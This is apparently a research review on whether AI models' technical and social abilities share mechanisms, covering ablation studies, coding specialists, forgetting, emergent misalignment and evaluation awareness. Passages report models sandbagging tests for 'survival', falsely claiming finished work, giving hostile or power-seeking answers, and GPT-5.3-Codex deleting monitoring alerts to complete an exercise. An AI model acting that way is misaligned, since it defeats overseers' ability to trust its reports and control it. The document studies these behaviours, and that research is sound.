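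Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, looked for the parameters that matter most for theory of mind by estimating how much changing each one would hurt a model's answers to false-belief stories. They excluded the parameters that mattered most for predicting ordinary text, then replaced the remaining sensitive parameters, at most 0.005% of those in each part of the model, with average values. Llama 3 8B's score on false-belief tasks fell from 62% to 49%. Of 14 models that track word order in the same way, 13 lost between 6 and 23 points. Changing random parameters had no such effect.

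The sensitive parameters probably aren't a small social module, because damaging them also made the models worse at repeating a passage of text and made most of them worse at MMLU's exam questions. These parameters are closely tied to how the models track the position of each word in a text. A false-belief story depends on who was in the room when, so a model that loses track of word order will fail it, and will fail other tasks too. In Jamba, which tracks word order differently, the researchers found no set of parameters that had this effect. They reported results for the amount of damage that lowered the theory-of-mind score most, out of about 25 settings, so the drops are somewhat exaggerated.

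Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, asked whether theory of mind relies on the same internal mechanisms as pragmatics, which means understanding what people mean beyond their literal words, as in irony or hints. Across 48 open models, the two abilities correlated at 0.68. In 20 of the models, the researchers found the units (single numbers in a layer's output) that responded differently to stories about beliefs than to similar stories without them, and set these to zero, up to 1% of all units. Scores fell on theory of mind and pragmatics, and also on entity tracking, which means keeping track of what is where as a story goes on.

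The researchers estimated that switching off an equal number of the least responsive units caused about three-quarters as much loss, so the damage was only partly specific to the most responsive units. The two tests of general language ability showed no clear loss, but the uncertainty was wide, and the researchers couldn't establish that pragmatics suffered more.

*Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study with a similar method, gave an even less clear result. It tested 11 language models and five that also handle images. The researchers picked "maths units" by comparing hard and easy arithmetic, and "social units" by comparing stories about false beliefs with stories about outdated photographs. Switching off the maths units hurt performance on theory of mind more than switching off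 the social units did. But switching off the social units did no more harm than switching off random ones, so the method may have failed to find the units that matter. The study used only ten stories of each kind, and the researchers acknowledge that the output of a whole layer may be too coarse a level at which to look for these units.

The best evidence for separation comes from Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. They studied six models with 24 billion to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks in four domains. Formal reasoning, which covers arithmetic, logic and computer code, is the closest to technical competence. For each task they wrote pairs of nearly identical questions with different answers, such as how Ali feels after winning a competition and how he feels after losing it. They then scored every neuron (a unit inside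 a layer) by

$$\text{attribution}_i = (z_i^{\text{original}} - z_i^{\text{alternative}})\,\nabla_i\mathcal{L},$$

where $z_i$ is the neuron's activity on each version of the question and $\nabla_i\mathcal{L}$ is how strongly the model's preference for the right answer responds to a small change in that neuron. A neuron scores highly if it reacts to the difference between the questions and that reaction affects the answer.

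They took the top 0.1% of neurons for one task, set their activity to what it would have been on the other version of the question, and measured the effect on every other task.

| Domain of the altered neurons | Accuracy lost on other tasks in the same domain | Accuracy lost in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
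| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

All six models showed the pattern. GPT-2, an old model that can't do the reasoning tasks, separated language from everything else but didn't separate the kinds of reasoning from each other. So in the large models, social reasoning and code mostly depend on different neurons. *Cognitive Mirrors* (2025) reports a similar specialisation in attention heads, the parts of a model that select which earlier words to use. Its eight functions include mathematics and logic but nothing social.

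This is hard to reconcile with a single ability located in one place, but the attribution formula tends to leave out neurons that different abilities share. A neuron that is equally active on both versions of a question scores zero, even if the model needs it to answer. Neurons that help a model follow any story or instruction would often score zero for this reason. The social tasks are also easy, and a model that knows winners are happy might still be a poor negotiator. The small loss for social reasoning suggests that social skill is either spread more widely than arithmetic or has more backups.

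Together, these studies fit Thomson's account better than either of Epoch's. Some neurons matter mainly for one kind of task, while general functions, such as tracking positions and entities, seem to support many kinds.

Even if the skills were completely separate in a finished model, that wouldn't show that they developed separately. Some people can no longer read after a stroke but can still speak, even though they relied on speech to learn to read. Similarly, a model could use general reasoning to learn social reasoning and end up with separate neurons for each.

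### What would tell the readings apart

To find out whether learning one skill improves another, researchers have to change what a model learns. They could train one copy of a partly trained model on extra chemistry text and an identical copy on the same amount of unrelated text, then test both on negotiation. The second copy is needed because training on more text of any kind might improve a model's grasp of language. They could also replace most of the training text about people with other material and test the model on chemistry.

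| Observation | One ability | Separately paid skills | Partly shared elements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores across many finished models | Rise together | Rise together | Rise together |
| Extra chemistry training | Negotiation improves about as much | Negotiation doesn't change | Negotiation improves a little |
| Text about people left out | Little social skill lost, or chemistry suffers too | Only social skill suffers | Social skill suffers most, chemistry a little |

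Comparing different companies' models can't answer this question, because the models differ in data, size and training methods all at once. Anthropic's models may be weaker at mathematics because practice at coding doesn't improve it, or because Anthropic trained them less on it.

OpenAI's observations of o3 come closer to answering this question because they cover one model over the course of its training. They are evidence that training for capability can change a strategic habit, but not that it improves strategic skill.

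Epoch suggests an easier test, in which researchers find an unusual benchmark that has not leaked into training data and check whether scores on it correlate with general capability. The image puzzles that Haznitrama and colleagues used may be unusual enough, and scores on them barely correlated with general capability, at least among ten models. Epoch points out two obstacles. Outsiders don't know what a model was trained on, so they can't tell which tasks are unusual for it. Tests on which the best models do badly also attract more attention, which would make skills look less connected than they are. Researchers who control the training text avoid the first obstacle, and some have already filtered dangerous science out of that text to see which other abilities remain.

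## What do models fine-tuned for one technical field still know about people and about themselves?

Comparing a specialist model with the general-purpose model it was built from is close to an experiment that could show whether models have one underlying ability or many. A developer trains a general-purpose model further on trillions of words of computer code and publishes both versions. Because the two had the same early training, most of the differences between them come from the code.

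Models fine-tuned for coding keep most of the general knowledge of the models they started from. It is harder to say whether they also keep the social skills, because developers usually publish a specialist model's scores on exams, common sense and its own field, but not on negotiation or theory of mind.

### How developers make a specialist

Developers train some specialist models from scratch, but they build most from general models. They continue pretraining the general model on text from the chosen field, then fine-tune it to follow instructions in that field. Meta made Code Llama this way in 2023 from its general Llama 2 models. The Qwen team at Alibaba did the same with Qwen2.5-Coder, a family of six coding models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters.

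*Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report* (Hui, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes three stages of training. In the first, the models trained on 5.2 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), 70% from code, 20% from general text and 10% from mathematics, learning to predict the next token and to fill in gaps in the middle of a file. In the second, they trained on about 300 billion tokens from whole software projects to learn how files fit together. In the third, the team fine-tuned them on programming questions with answers, many written by other language models. The team removed most of the examples without code, because too many of those made the models worse at programming.

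The extra pretraining used 5.5 trillion tokens, most of them code. Qwen says it pretrained the general Qwen2.5 models on up to 18 trillion, so the specialist models got at least 30% more. The team also included general text from Qwen2.5's own pretraining data to preserve general abilities. The code data also contained prose that people wrote for each other, including tutorials, blogs and pull requests, in which programmers propose changes and usually discuss them.

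Developers can also specialise a model more than once. *DeepSeek-Coder* (2024) describes how DeepSeek trained its general 7-billion-parameter model on two trillion more tokens to make DeepSeek-Coder-v1.5. DeepSeek then trained that model further to make a mathematics specialist, described in *DeepSeekMath* (2024).

### What a coding specialist keeps

Qwen and Hui et al. tested the general and coding models on MMLU, an exam with four options per question. The table shows results for the whole exam, then for its science, technology, engineering and mathematics subjects. "Knowledge kept" is the share of the general model's points above the 25% expected from guessing that the coding model retains. At 7 billion parameters, for example, the general model scored 49.2 points above guessing and the coding model scored 43.0, so the coding model kept 87%.

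| Parameters | MMLU, general model | MMLU, coding specialist | Knowledge kept | Science subjects, general model | Science subjects, coding specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 47.5% | 42.0% | 76% | 39.8% | 34.4% |
| 1.5 billion | 60.9% | 53.6% | 80% | 54.8% | 49.0% |
| 3 billion | 65.6% | 61.2% | 89% | 62.5% | 56.0% |
| 7 billion | 74.2% | 68.0% | 87% | 72.3% | 67.6% |
| 14 billion | 79.7% | 75.2% | 92% | 76.4% | 73.9% |
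| 32 billion | 83.3% | 79.1% | 93% | 80.9% | 75.1% |

Every specialist model lost something, and the larger ones lost a smaller share. But the 7-billion-parameter model's average score for writing programs in eight languages rose from 50.3% to 57.5%.

The specialists lost an average of 5.1 points on the science subjects and 5.4 on the whole exam, which also covers subjects such as history, law and psychology. If training on code had mainly displaced knowledge of people and institutions, the science scores should have fallen much less than the others, so the loss seems to be general.

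Average scores can hide forgetting, because a model may lose some correct answers and gain others. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues therefore compared models question by question in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025). For example, a model that gets 80 of 100 questions right before specialising and 76 after may have forgotten ten answers and gained six, though its score fell by only four points.

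Some of those ten may have been lucky guesses. Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows an answer or guesses at random. With four options, random guessing gets one answer right for every three wrong on average, so 20 wrong answers imply about 6.7 lucky ones. If the model now gets 24% of questions wrong, about 1.6 of the lucky answers would turn wrong by chance, leaving 8.4 that the model forgot. The correction is rough because models are often confidently wrong instead of guessing.

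They applied this method to Qwen2.5-Coder and Qwen2.5-Math, using 12 benchmarks that they sorted into nine groups, including common sense, culture, and language and communication. Forgetting was low to moderate and no single group accounted for it, though the mathematics models forgot significantly more than the coding models. Larger models forgot slightly less, as in the MMLU scores.

Other kinds of training reduce cultural knowledge more. General base models that developers trained to reason at length lost little knowledge overall but a lot of cultural knowledge. Knowing a society's customs is part of understanding its people, so reasoning training may reduce strategic knowledge more than code training does.

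Harmon and colleagues also found that gains in the specialist's own field rarely improved its other abilities, which is evidence against a single underlying ability. In contrast, *DeepSeekMath* reports that DeepSeek's mathematics specialist did much better than its coding predecessor on MMLU and on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. But the models worked through those questions step by step before answering, so some of the gain may come from better reasoning rather than wider knowledge. Both results are consistent with Thomson's account, in which skills share some elements but not others.

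Models specialized in medicine show a similar pattern. *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (2026) tested models adapted to German clinical text on exam knowledge, school science, arithmetic and everyday scenes (HellaSwag), all in German. It reports no catastrophic forgetting (severe loss of old abilities during new training) and small improvements in several cases.

None of these tests measures strategic competence directly. Hui and colleagues list six tests of general language ability for their base models, covering exam knowledge, school science, popular misconceptions and common sense. HellaSwag and WinoGrande come closest to testing social understanding. In WinoGrande, the model works out which of two people or things a sentence refers to. Neither the coding list nor the clinical one includes a test of persuasion, theory of mind or a model's knowledge of its own situation.

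The claim that specialised models keep their social skills is an inference from their scores on other subjects. In SocialGym, general knowledge predicted skill at hidden-role games fairly well across general-purpose models, but specialising a model could break that link. To test the claim directly, anyone could download Qwen2.5-14B and its coding version, give both ToMBench's questions about what people believe, and have them play Werewolves.

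### When specialists forget

*The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) traces research on catastrophic forgetting back to 1989. A tiny model shows why it happens and why a little general text can prevent it. Imagine a model with two parameters, $a$ and $b$, which both start at 0. Its error at conversation is $a^2$, so it converses perfectly as long as $a$ is 0. Its error at coding is

$$(a + b - 2)^2,$$

so it codes perfectly when $a$ and $b$ add up to 2. Training moves the parameters in whichever direction reduces the error fastest. If the developer trains on code alone, raising $a$ helps exactly as much as raising $b$, so both rise together and stop at 1. The model now codes perfectly, but its conversation has suffered, since $a$ is no longer 0.

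The damage was avoidable, because $a = 0$ and $b = 2$ would have worked for both skills. Training on a mixture of code and conversation reaches those values, since they are the only ones that make both errors 0. Even a small share of conversation is enough, though training takes longer when the share is smaller. Real models have billions of parameters, which give them many more ways to learn new skills while keeping old ones. This may be why larger models forget less.

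Hui and colleagues compared three mixtures on trial versions of their 7-billion-parameter specialist.

| Training mixture | MMLU | HellaSwag | Common coding tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the general Qwen2.5-7B) | 74.2% | 80.2% | |
| 70% code, 20% text, 10% mathematics | 62.9% | 73.5% | 48.3% |
| 85% code, 10% text, 5% mathematics | 56.8% | 70.0% | 43.3% |
| Code only | 42.8% | 58.3% | 49.8% |

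The trial versions were weaker than the finished model, which scored 68.0% on MMLU, but they differed greatly from one another. If they started from Qwen2.5-7B as the finished model did, training on code alone removed nearly two-thirds of the model's exam knowledge above guessing and a smaller share, 40%, of its common sense about everyday scenes.

Hui and colleagues chose the training mixture with the most general text because it did best overall, and they suggest that text and mathematics may also help with coding. But the code-only model did slightly better on coding, at 49.8% to 48.3%, and also led on a second coding test. General knowledge seems to have contributed little to writing short programs. A company that wanted only that skill could have given up the general knowledge without losing coding performance, so the specialist model knows about the world because its developers decided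 to preserve that knowledge.

DeepSeek's two coding models show how much the starting point matters. The first, which DeepSeek trained from scratch mainly on code, scored 36.6% on MMLU and 53.8% on HellaSwag. The second, which began as a general model, scored 49.1% and 69.9%, and was only marginally worse at coding.

Forgetting also depends on how long the specialised training lasts. *EvoLM* (2025) studied a one-billion-parameter model first trained on 160 billion tokens of general text. Its general performance worsened as it was trained on more field text, up to 50 billion tokens. Replay, which mixes in some of the original text, helped. The best mix was about 8 billion tokens of original text, or 5% of the initial training amount, with 42 billion of field text. Replaying 1.6 billion or 16 billion tokens worked less well.

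Adding several specialities to one model is riskier than adding one. *Upcycling Language Models for Multiple Specialized Domains* (2026) studies models that have several copies of some of their parts, called experts, and a router that decides which experts process each word. Every existing method it tested for building such models lowered average general scores, in both Llama and Qwen models. Keeping the general expert unchanged did not prevent the loss, because the new experts could still affect answers to general questions. The paper's own method trains the router to favour the general expert for such questions, and it had the best general scores.

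Researchers disagree about whether larger models forget less. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* cites a 2023 study in which forgetting worsened as models grew from one billion to seven billion parameters, the opposite of the Qwen pattern. That study fine-tuned its models on one task after another, whereas Hui and colleagues mixed general text into a very long training run. Harmon and colleagues argue that laboratory set-ups like the 2023 one exaggerate forgetting compared with the training that companies do. The Qwen scores support this argument, at least for developers who want to keep general abilities.

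### Lost or hard to reach?

A model fine-tuned for one field may fail a test even though it still has the knowledge. Harmon and colleagues describe how a coding model might correctly name the president of the United States but then carry on writing code, so that the marking program can't find the answer. Showing the model a few examples of the expected format helped. They attribute part of the measured forgetting to the model's weaker ability to follow instructions. According to *The Finetuner's Fallacy*, other researchers have also found that further training weakens instruction-following, ability in other languages, and the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy.

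*Awakening the Sleeping Agent* (2026) describes a stronger case. Goedel Prover, a model that writes computer-checkable mathematical proofs, had lost its general ability to use software tools. A little further training in its own field restored much of that ability, even for tasks unrelated to mathematics. Specialising had apparently hidden the ability more than removed it.

Low scores are weak evidence of safety, because a model fine-tuned for chemistry that does badly on a test of manipulation might lack the skill, or might just have stopped answering that kind of question properly. High scores are easier to interpret, because a model can hardly do well on a carefully made test without the knowledge.

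### Hostile answers from models trained on bad code

*Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a study of safety training, incidentally provided evidence about what coding specialists know. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and several other models, including Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, the largest of Qwen's coding specialists, on 6,000 examples of insecure code. In each example, a user asks for help with a program, and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning it.

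*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reproduces an example in which a user asks for a program that fetches alerts from a web address. The assistant adds a check meant to allow only addresses belonging to the user's company. But in the notation it uses, an ordinary full stop matches any character, so an address such as notmycompany.com, which anybody could register, would pass.

After this training, Betley and colleagues asked the models questions unrelated to programming. Some answers praised dictators or recommended crimes. GPT-4o also expressed a willingness to harm people, a wish to preserve itself, and ambitions to take over the world. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment and found it most strongly in GPT-4o and the Qwen coding specialist.

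Another model rated every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned only if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, which excluded gibberish. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions that the researchers had picked because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions that they had chosen in advance, the rate was 6%, which is the fairer estimate.

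In one control, models trained on secure code did not become misaligned. In a second, the flawed code was nearly identical to that in the original dataset, but the user asked for it as teaching material for a security course, and the misalignment largely disappeared. The assistant harms a user who trusts it in the original dataset but not in the second control. To respond to that difference, a model needs some concept of what the user knows and wants.

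The second control did not hold up in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a general model. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) found that the model gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time after training on insecure code, and 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the educational version. The first training step did push the model towards misaligned answers slightly more when the code was secretly insecure, but that difference didn't show up in its answers. The evidence for sensitivity to intentions therefore comes mainly from larger models such as GPT-4o.

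#### Where the hostility came from

The training examples contained nothing about dictators, crime or AI taking power, so the models must have learned these ideas earlier. The Qwen specialist probably learned them in its general pretraining or from the general text mixed in with the code, since its instruction training left out most examples without code. Its 5.5 trillion tokens of specialised pretraining had not erased them. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) compares this specialist before instruction training, after it, and after further training on insecure code. It argues that the insecure code makes a model misbehave broadly by eroding its earlier safety training, which would mean that the model had already learned hostile ideas.

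Nadaf looked for such earlier material inside the general 14-billion-parameter model. He had the model read the same response twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as carefully cautious. Because the response was identical, the difference in the model's internal activity reflected how it represented the speaker. He repeated this in four unrelated fields, including code and sports, and the differences pointed in much the same directions in all four. They overlapped at 0.51 on a scale where random directions overlap at 0.0008.

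He then changed those directions and watched what the model did.

| Change to the model | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Misalignment training, nothing blocked | 27.7% |
| The same training with the reckless directions blocked | 0.0% |
| No misalignment training, with the reckless directions added | up to 45.4% |

Blocking random directions changed nothing. This suggests that the model already had a general notion of a reckless person, which it applied to both programmers and athletes, and that the narrow training activated it. But the evidence comes from one researcher and one model. Blocking the chosen directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour, so the intervention wasn't precise. Nadaf started from a model that had already been instruction-tuned, so he can't say at which stage the notion arose.

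#### How often it happens

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models. They gave each model 240 unfinished sentences in eight categories, such as power-seeking, deception and self-preservation, and had Claude Haiku 4.5 score the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. To separate the effect of insecure code from that of fine-tuning in general, they compared each model with a copy trained on secure code. They ran everything twice with different random starting points.

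Given an unfinished sentence about being betrayed by someone trusted, DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, while the version trained on insecure code wrote that it would "track them down and confront them with a gun".

| Model | Parameters | Alignment points lost, run 1 | Alignment points lost, run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 | 4.42 |
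| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |
| Seven others | 4 billion to 120 billion | None significant | None significant |

GPT-4o became misaligned again, but only two of the 12 open models did so in both runs, and each of those two has more than 200 billion parameters. Across the 13 models, the correlation between size and the strength of the effect was 0.67. Schreiber and Goldstein also cite a study that found no misaligned answers in Qwen3-32B after training on insecure code.

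Qwen's coding specialist has about as many parameters as that model, so its misalignment in Betley and colleagues' study is surprising. The misalignment is probably real, because another team that Schreiber and Goldstein cite reduced emergent misalignment about tenfold in the same specialist. Heavy training on code may make a lesson about code more influential, but this is a guess, because the two Qwen models also differ in age and training.

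Models can also learn to write bad code without starting to give hostile answers. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model during training and found that, on average, models had learned 93% of the task before any misalignment appeared. Stopping training at that point would have prevented it.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) applied the same procedure to eight open models and 13 training datasets, and measured eight kinds of misaligned behaviour separately. Models with almost the same overall rate of misalignment could differ substantially in which behaviours they showed.

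#### What the hostile answers are evidence of

Emergent misalignment is evidence of what a specialist model knows only when the misalignment appears. A specialist that starts recommending dictatorship has some concept of people, power and its own status as an AI. The seven models that showed no effect may have the same concepts but more robust safety training, so we can't infer what they know from the lack of an effect.

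The probe is also weak evidence of skill. Models learn from text that contains many stories about machines that want to rule the world, and a model can repeat what those machines say without being able to carry out their plans. The coherence score only measures whether an answer makes sense. If anything, a more skilled model that wanted to harm people would not tell an interviewer so. To find out whether the specialist can use what it knows about people, researchers would have to give it a task it can win or lose, such as a negotiation or a game of Werewolves.

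### Do coding models know when they are being tested?

OpenAI's Codex models are the most capable coding specialists for which outside evaluators have reported on evaluation awareness, though they are closer to general models than Qwen2.5-Coder is. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5.2 System Card* describes GPT-5.2-Codex as a version of GPT-5.2 optimised for coding tasks with many steps. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), the preceding model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, started from a reasoning model trained on tasks in software engineering, mathematics, research, medicine and computer use, and was then trained on real programming work such as code review.

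Coding specialists like Codex-Max keep a lot of knowledge from other fields, including dual-use knowledge. Codex-Max scored 77% on questions about the practical know-how behind biological weapons, higher than the other models OpenAI compared and close to the 80% that experts reached by consensus. OpenAI treats it as a high risk in biology and chemistry, as it does GPT-5.

Apollo Research evaluated Codex-Max for deception and sabotage and found that it showed awareness of being evaluated about as often as GPT-5, though the system card gives no figures. Its capability and tendency to scheme were also comparable to those of other recent models, including GPT-5. In *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)*, GPT-5 sometimes deliberately did badly on tests to avoid having its capabilities removed. A model has to know something about its situation to do that, and training for coding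 seems to have left this knowledge intact in Codex-Max.

Fine-tuning Codex-Max for coding may have strengthened some habits that depend on knowledge of people or of itself. Apollo found that, on particular tasks, Codex-Max falsely claimed to have finished its work, or strategically underperformed, more often than GPT-5 did. Apollo suggests that this may indicate a greater tendency to exploit the way tasks are scored. This would fit what OpenAI and Apollo saw in o3, where rewarding success at tasks led the model to reason more about tests and graders. Coding practice involves many automatic tests, so it gives a model many chances to learn that habit. But the differences could also come from other changes between the two models.

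In OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, Apollo reports that the model sometimes deliberately underperformed on biology or chemistry questions, even when nobody had given it a goal that this would serve. In some cases its reasoning mentioned "optimizing for survival" by avoiding restrictions on its deployment. That reasoning combines three facts about the model's situation: a developer decides whether to release it, test results influence that decision, and a high score can count against it. Apollo still found low rates of deception overall, similar to those of GPT-5 and GPT-5.2-Codex.

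The most striking example of a coding model dealing with people who were watching it comes from a hacking exercise. GPT-5.3-Codex had to break into a machine without setting off too many alarms. It set off too many, and the system stopped it from finishing. The model then found a key in a log file, used it to enter the system that stored the alerts, deleted them, and completed the task. OpenAI had not intended this route and closed it. The model then kept trying similar tricks without success.

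Covering its tracks was part of the model's task, so the exercise is evidence of skill at hiding but not of an inclination to hide. The skill was also technical, since the model defeated a monitoring system and did not have to deceive a person. GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of a separate set of exercises that test planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks. It scored 0.88 out of 1 on Apollo's sabotage tests, against 0.75 for the general GPT-5.2, but those tests specified what to sabotage and didn't measure whether the model could hide the sabotage from a realistic monitor.

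The Codex results are weak evidence about specialists that developers have trained much further from their general starting point, such as Qwen2.5-Coder or Goedel Prover. Manek's direct questions about whether a text comes from a test would work on Qwen's coding models too, but comparing their answers with those of the general models would probably reveal little. Even the larger general Qwen2.5 models did little better than guessing, so their coding versions had little situational awareness to lose.

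## Which technically strong systems know nothing about people?

Specialized coding models have some knowledge of people because their developers started from general models. To find technical skill without that knowledge, we have to look at systems that were never trained on ordinary text. Several of these are among the best in the world at their tasks, and none can take in information about a person.

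| System | Trained on | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Games against itself | A board position | Promising moves and a likely result |
| Tiny Recursive Model | Small sets of puzzles | An unsolved grid | A solved grid |
| AlphaFold 3 | Structures of molecules | Protein, DNA or RNA sequences and chemical formulas | The position of every atom |
| ESM3 | Protein sequences | Part of a protein | The rest of it |
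| Evo 2 | Genomes | A stretch of DNA | The letters likely to follow |

### Games and puzzles

AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, plays chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). As Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe, it starts with the rules and random moves, and learns by playing itself. For each position, its network produces a list of move probabilities, $\mathbf{p}$, and a predicted result, $v$, between −1 for a loss and 1 for a win. A search then plays out many continuations and produces improved move probabilities, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$. After the game, training adjusts the network's parameters, $\theta$, to reduce

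$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2,$$

where $z$ is the actual result. If the network predicted 0.2 and then won, the first term is $(1 - 0.2)^2$, or 0.64. The second term moves the network's probabilities towards the search's, and the third keeps the parameters small. Everything in the formula comes from AlphaZero's own games, so training can't teach it anything about people.

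After four hours of training, AlphaZero was stronger than Stockfish, a world-champion chess program. In a 100-game match, the fully trained version won 28 games and drew 72, although it examined only 80,000 positions a second compared with Stockfish's 70 million. It also discovered on its own the 12 openings that people play most often.

Chess doesn't require theory of mind, since both players can see the whole board. AlphaZero's skill at chess doesn't extend to other board games. Silver and colleagues used the same method for chess, shogi and Go but trained a separate network for each.

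The smallest example is the Tiny Recursive Model, which has seven million parameters (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025). The paper that introduced it, *Less is More*, won first prize for papers in a competition based on the ARC-AGI puzzles (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). Each puzzle has two or three examples of one coloured grid turning into another, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

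The model keeps three things in memory: the puzzle, its current answer and some working notes. It revises the notes six times and then the answer once. It runs this cycle three times per round for 16 rounds, so one puzzle takes 336 passes through a network with only two layers. Adding layers made the model worse at Sudoku, probably because it had too few puzzles to learn from.

For ARC-AGI-1, the first version of the benchmark, Jolicoeur-Martineau used 800 puzzles and 160 from a related collection. She made 1,000 altered copies of each by swapping colours and rotating, reflecting or shifting the grids. The model scored 44.6%. DeepSeek's R1, with about 96,000 times as many parameters, scored 15.8%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.0%. Grok 4 scored 66.7%, and general models have since moved far ahead. In July 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation reported 97.5% for Claude Opus 5.

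The Tiny Recursive Model is the weakest of these counterexamples, because solving grid puzzles is only loosely technical. The model also learns a separate code for each puzzle, so a new puzzle would probably need more training. The version that did best on Sudoku solved 87.4% of those puzzles but no mazes, while another version solved 85.3% of the mazes.

### Molecules and genomes

AlphaFold 3 helps scientists by predicting the structures of biological molecules. Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*. They trained it on structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive, and on some structures predicted by an earlier AlphaFold. It starts with atoms in random positions and moves them step by step into a plausible arrangement.

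AlphaFold 3 was tested on 428 structures, each of a protein with a small molecule attached. A prediction counted as correct if the small molecule's atoms were on average within two ångströms (about the width of two atoms) of their measured positions. AlphaFold 3 greatly outperformed Vina, a standard program for this task, although Vina was given information from the measured structures that AlphaFold 3 didn't have. AlphaFold 3 was less reliable on chains of sugars attached to proteins, getting 42% of them right.

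AlphaFold 3 also captures less biology than its accuracy suggests. In the 428-structure test, 4.4% of its predictions got the handedness of a molecule wrong, like a left glove in place of a right one. It predicts static structures, so it can miss how a protein moves. One test protein is open when alone and closed when a drug binds to it, but AlphaFold 3 always predicted the closed form.

ESM3 is trained much like a language model, but on proteins. According to *Tools For Building Artificial Biological Nanostructures*, it learned from hundreds of millions of protein sequences by filling in missing parts. Researchers used it to design a fluorescent protein that shares only 58% of its sequence with the closest known relative. *Multimodal diffusion for joint design of protein sequence and structure* reports that about 17 of 88 designs glowed in the first attempt, and that the one the researchers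 chose to develop was about 50 times dimmer than natural fluorescent proteins.

Evo 2 is the most informative case because it resembles a large language model in almost every way except its data. *From rules to foundation models*, a review of models for designing gene-silencing drugs, reports that its larger version has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about 9.3 trillion letters of DNA from more than 100,000 genomes. That is about half the 18 trillion tokens that Qwen reports for its general models. A commentary, *Genomic language models could transform medicine but not yet*, describes Evo 2 as equal in scale to the leading text models.

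Evo 2 can estimate whether a mutation is harmful without any training on the disease. It calculates how probable a stretch of DNA is with and without the mutation, and takes the difference:

$$\Delta = \log P(\text{mutated}) - \log P(\text{original}).$$

A strongly negative $\Delta$ means that the mutated DNA looks unlike DNA that has survived evolution, which suggests the mutation is harmful. *Beyond the Black Box*, a small independent study, tested this on 309 mutations of one gene linked to a blood vessel disorder. The smaller version of Evo 2 had an AUROC of 0.80, where 0.5 is guessing. Only 13 of the mutations were harmless, so the true value could be anywhere from 0.66 to 0.92. On 39 mutations that several programs had scored, Evo 2 had an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.94 for AlphaMissense, a program built to assess protein mutations.

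Evo 2 has no knowledge of people despite its size and training method, so these alone do not produce social skill. Whatever makes social and technical scores rise together in language models must depend on what is in the text they are trained on.

#### Competence that could do harm

Some of this skill is dual-use. AlphaFold 3 predicts how molecules attach to proteins, which is how both drugs and nerve agents work. In one of Abramson and colleagues' examples, it predicted the structure of a human coronavirus's spike protein with antibodies attached, scoring 83 out of 100. Knowing where antibodies attach helps people design vaccines, and could also help somebody alter a virus to escape those antibodies.

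Models can also write whole genomes. *A comprehensive survey of genome language models in bioinformatics* describes megaDNA, which was trained on the genomes of bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. It generates artificial genomes tens of thousands of letters long, with genes arranged much as in nature. An earlier version of Evo can write new genes for a chosen purpose. Bacterial genes with related functions tend to sit near each other, so researchers can prompt Evo with the neighbours of the kind of gene they want, as *Semantic design of functional de novo genes from a genomic language model* explains.

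A model like megaDNA has no knowledge of what a virus does to a person, or that people exist, so any intention or plan to cause harm would have to come from the user. A generated genome that resembles a natural one may not produce a working virus, and these examples are evidence of what the systems can do but don't measure risk.

### Models that read only science or only code

Language models trained on a narrow kind of human writing are harder to classify. The best-documented example is Meta's Galactica (Taylor, Kardas and colleagues, 2022). It is old and weak by today's standards, but few models of its size have had such restricted training. Papers made up 83% of its 106 billion training tokens, and most of the rest was code, reference works and scientific databases.

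Taylor and colleagues gave Galactica 57 tasks, most of them not about science, from a large collection of tests called BIG-bench. The version with 120 billion parameters averaged 45.3%. Two larger models trained on general text, OPT and BLOOM, averaged 42.6% and 42.2%. Six of the tasks come closest to testing whether a model understands people.

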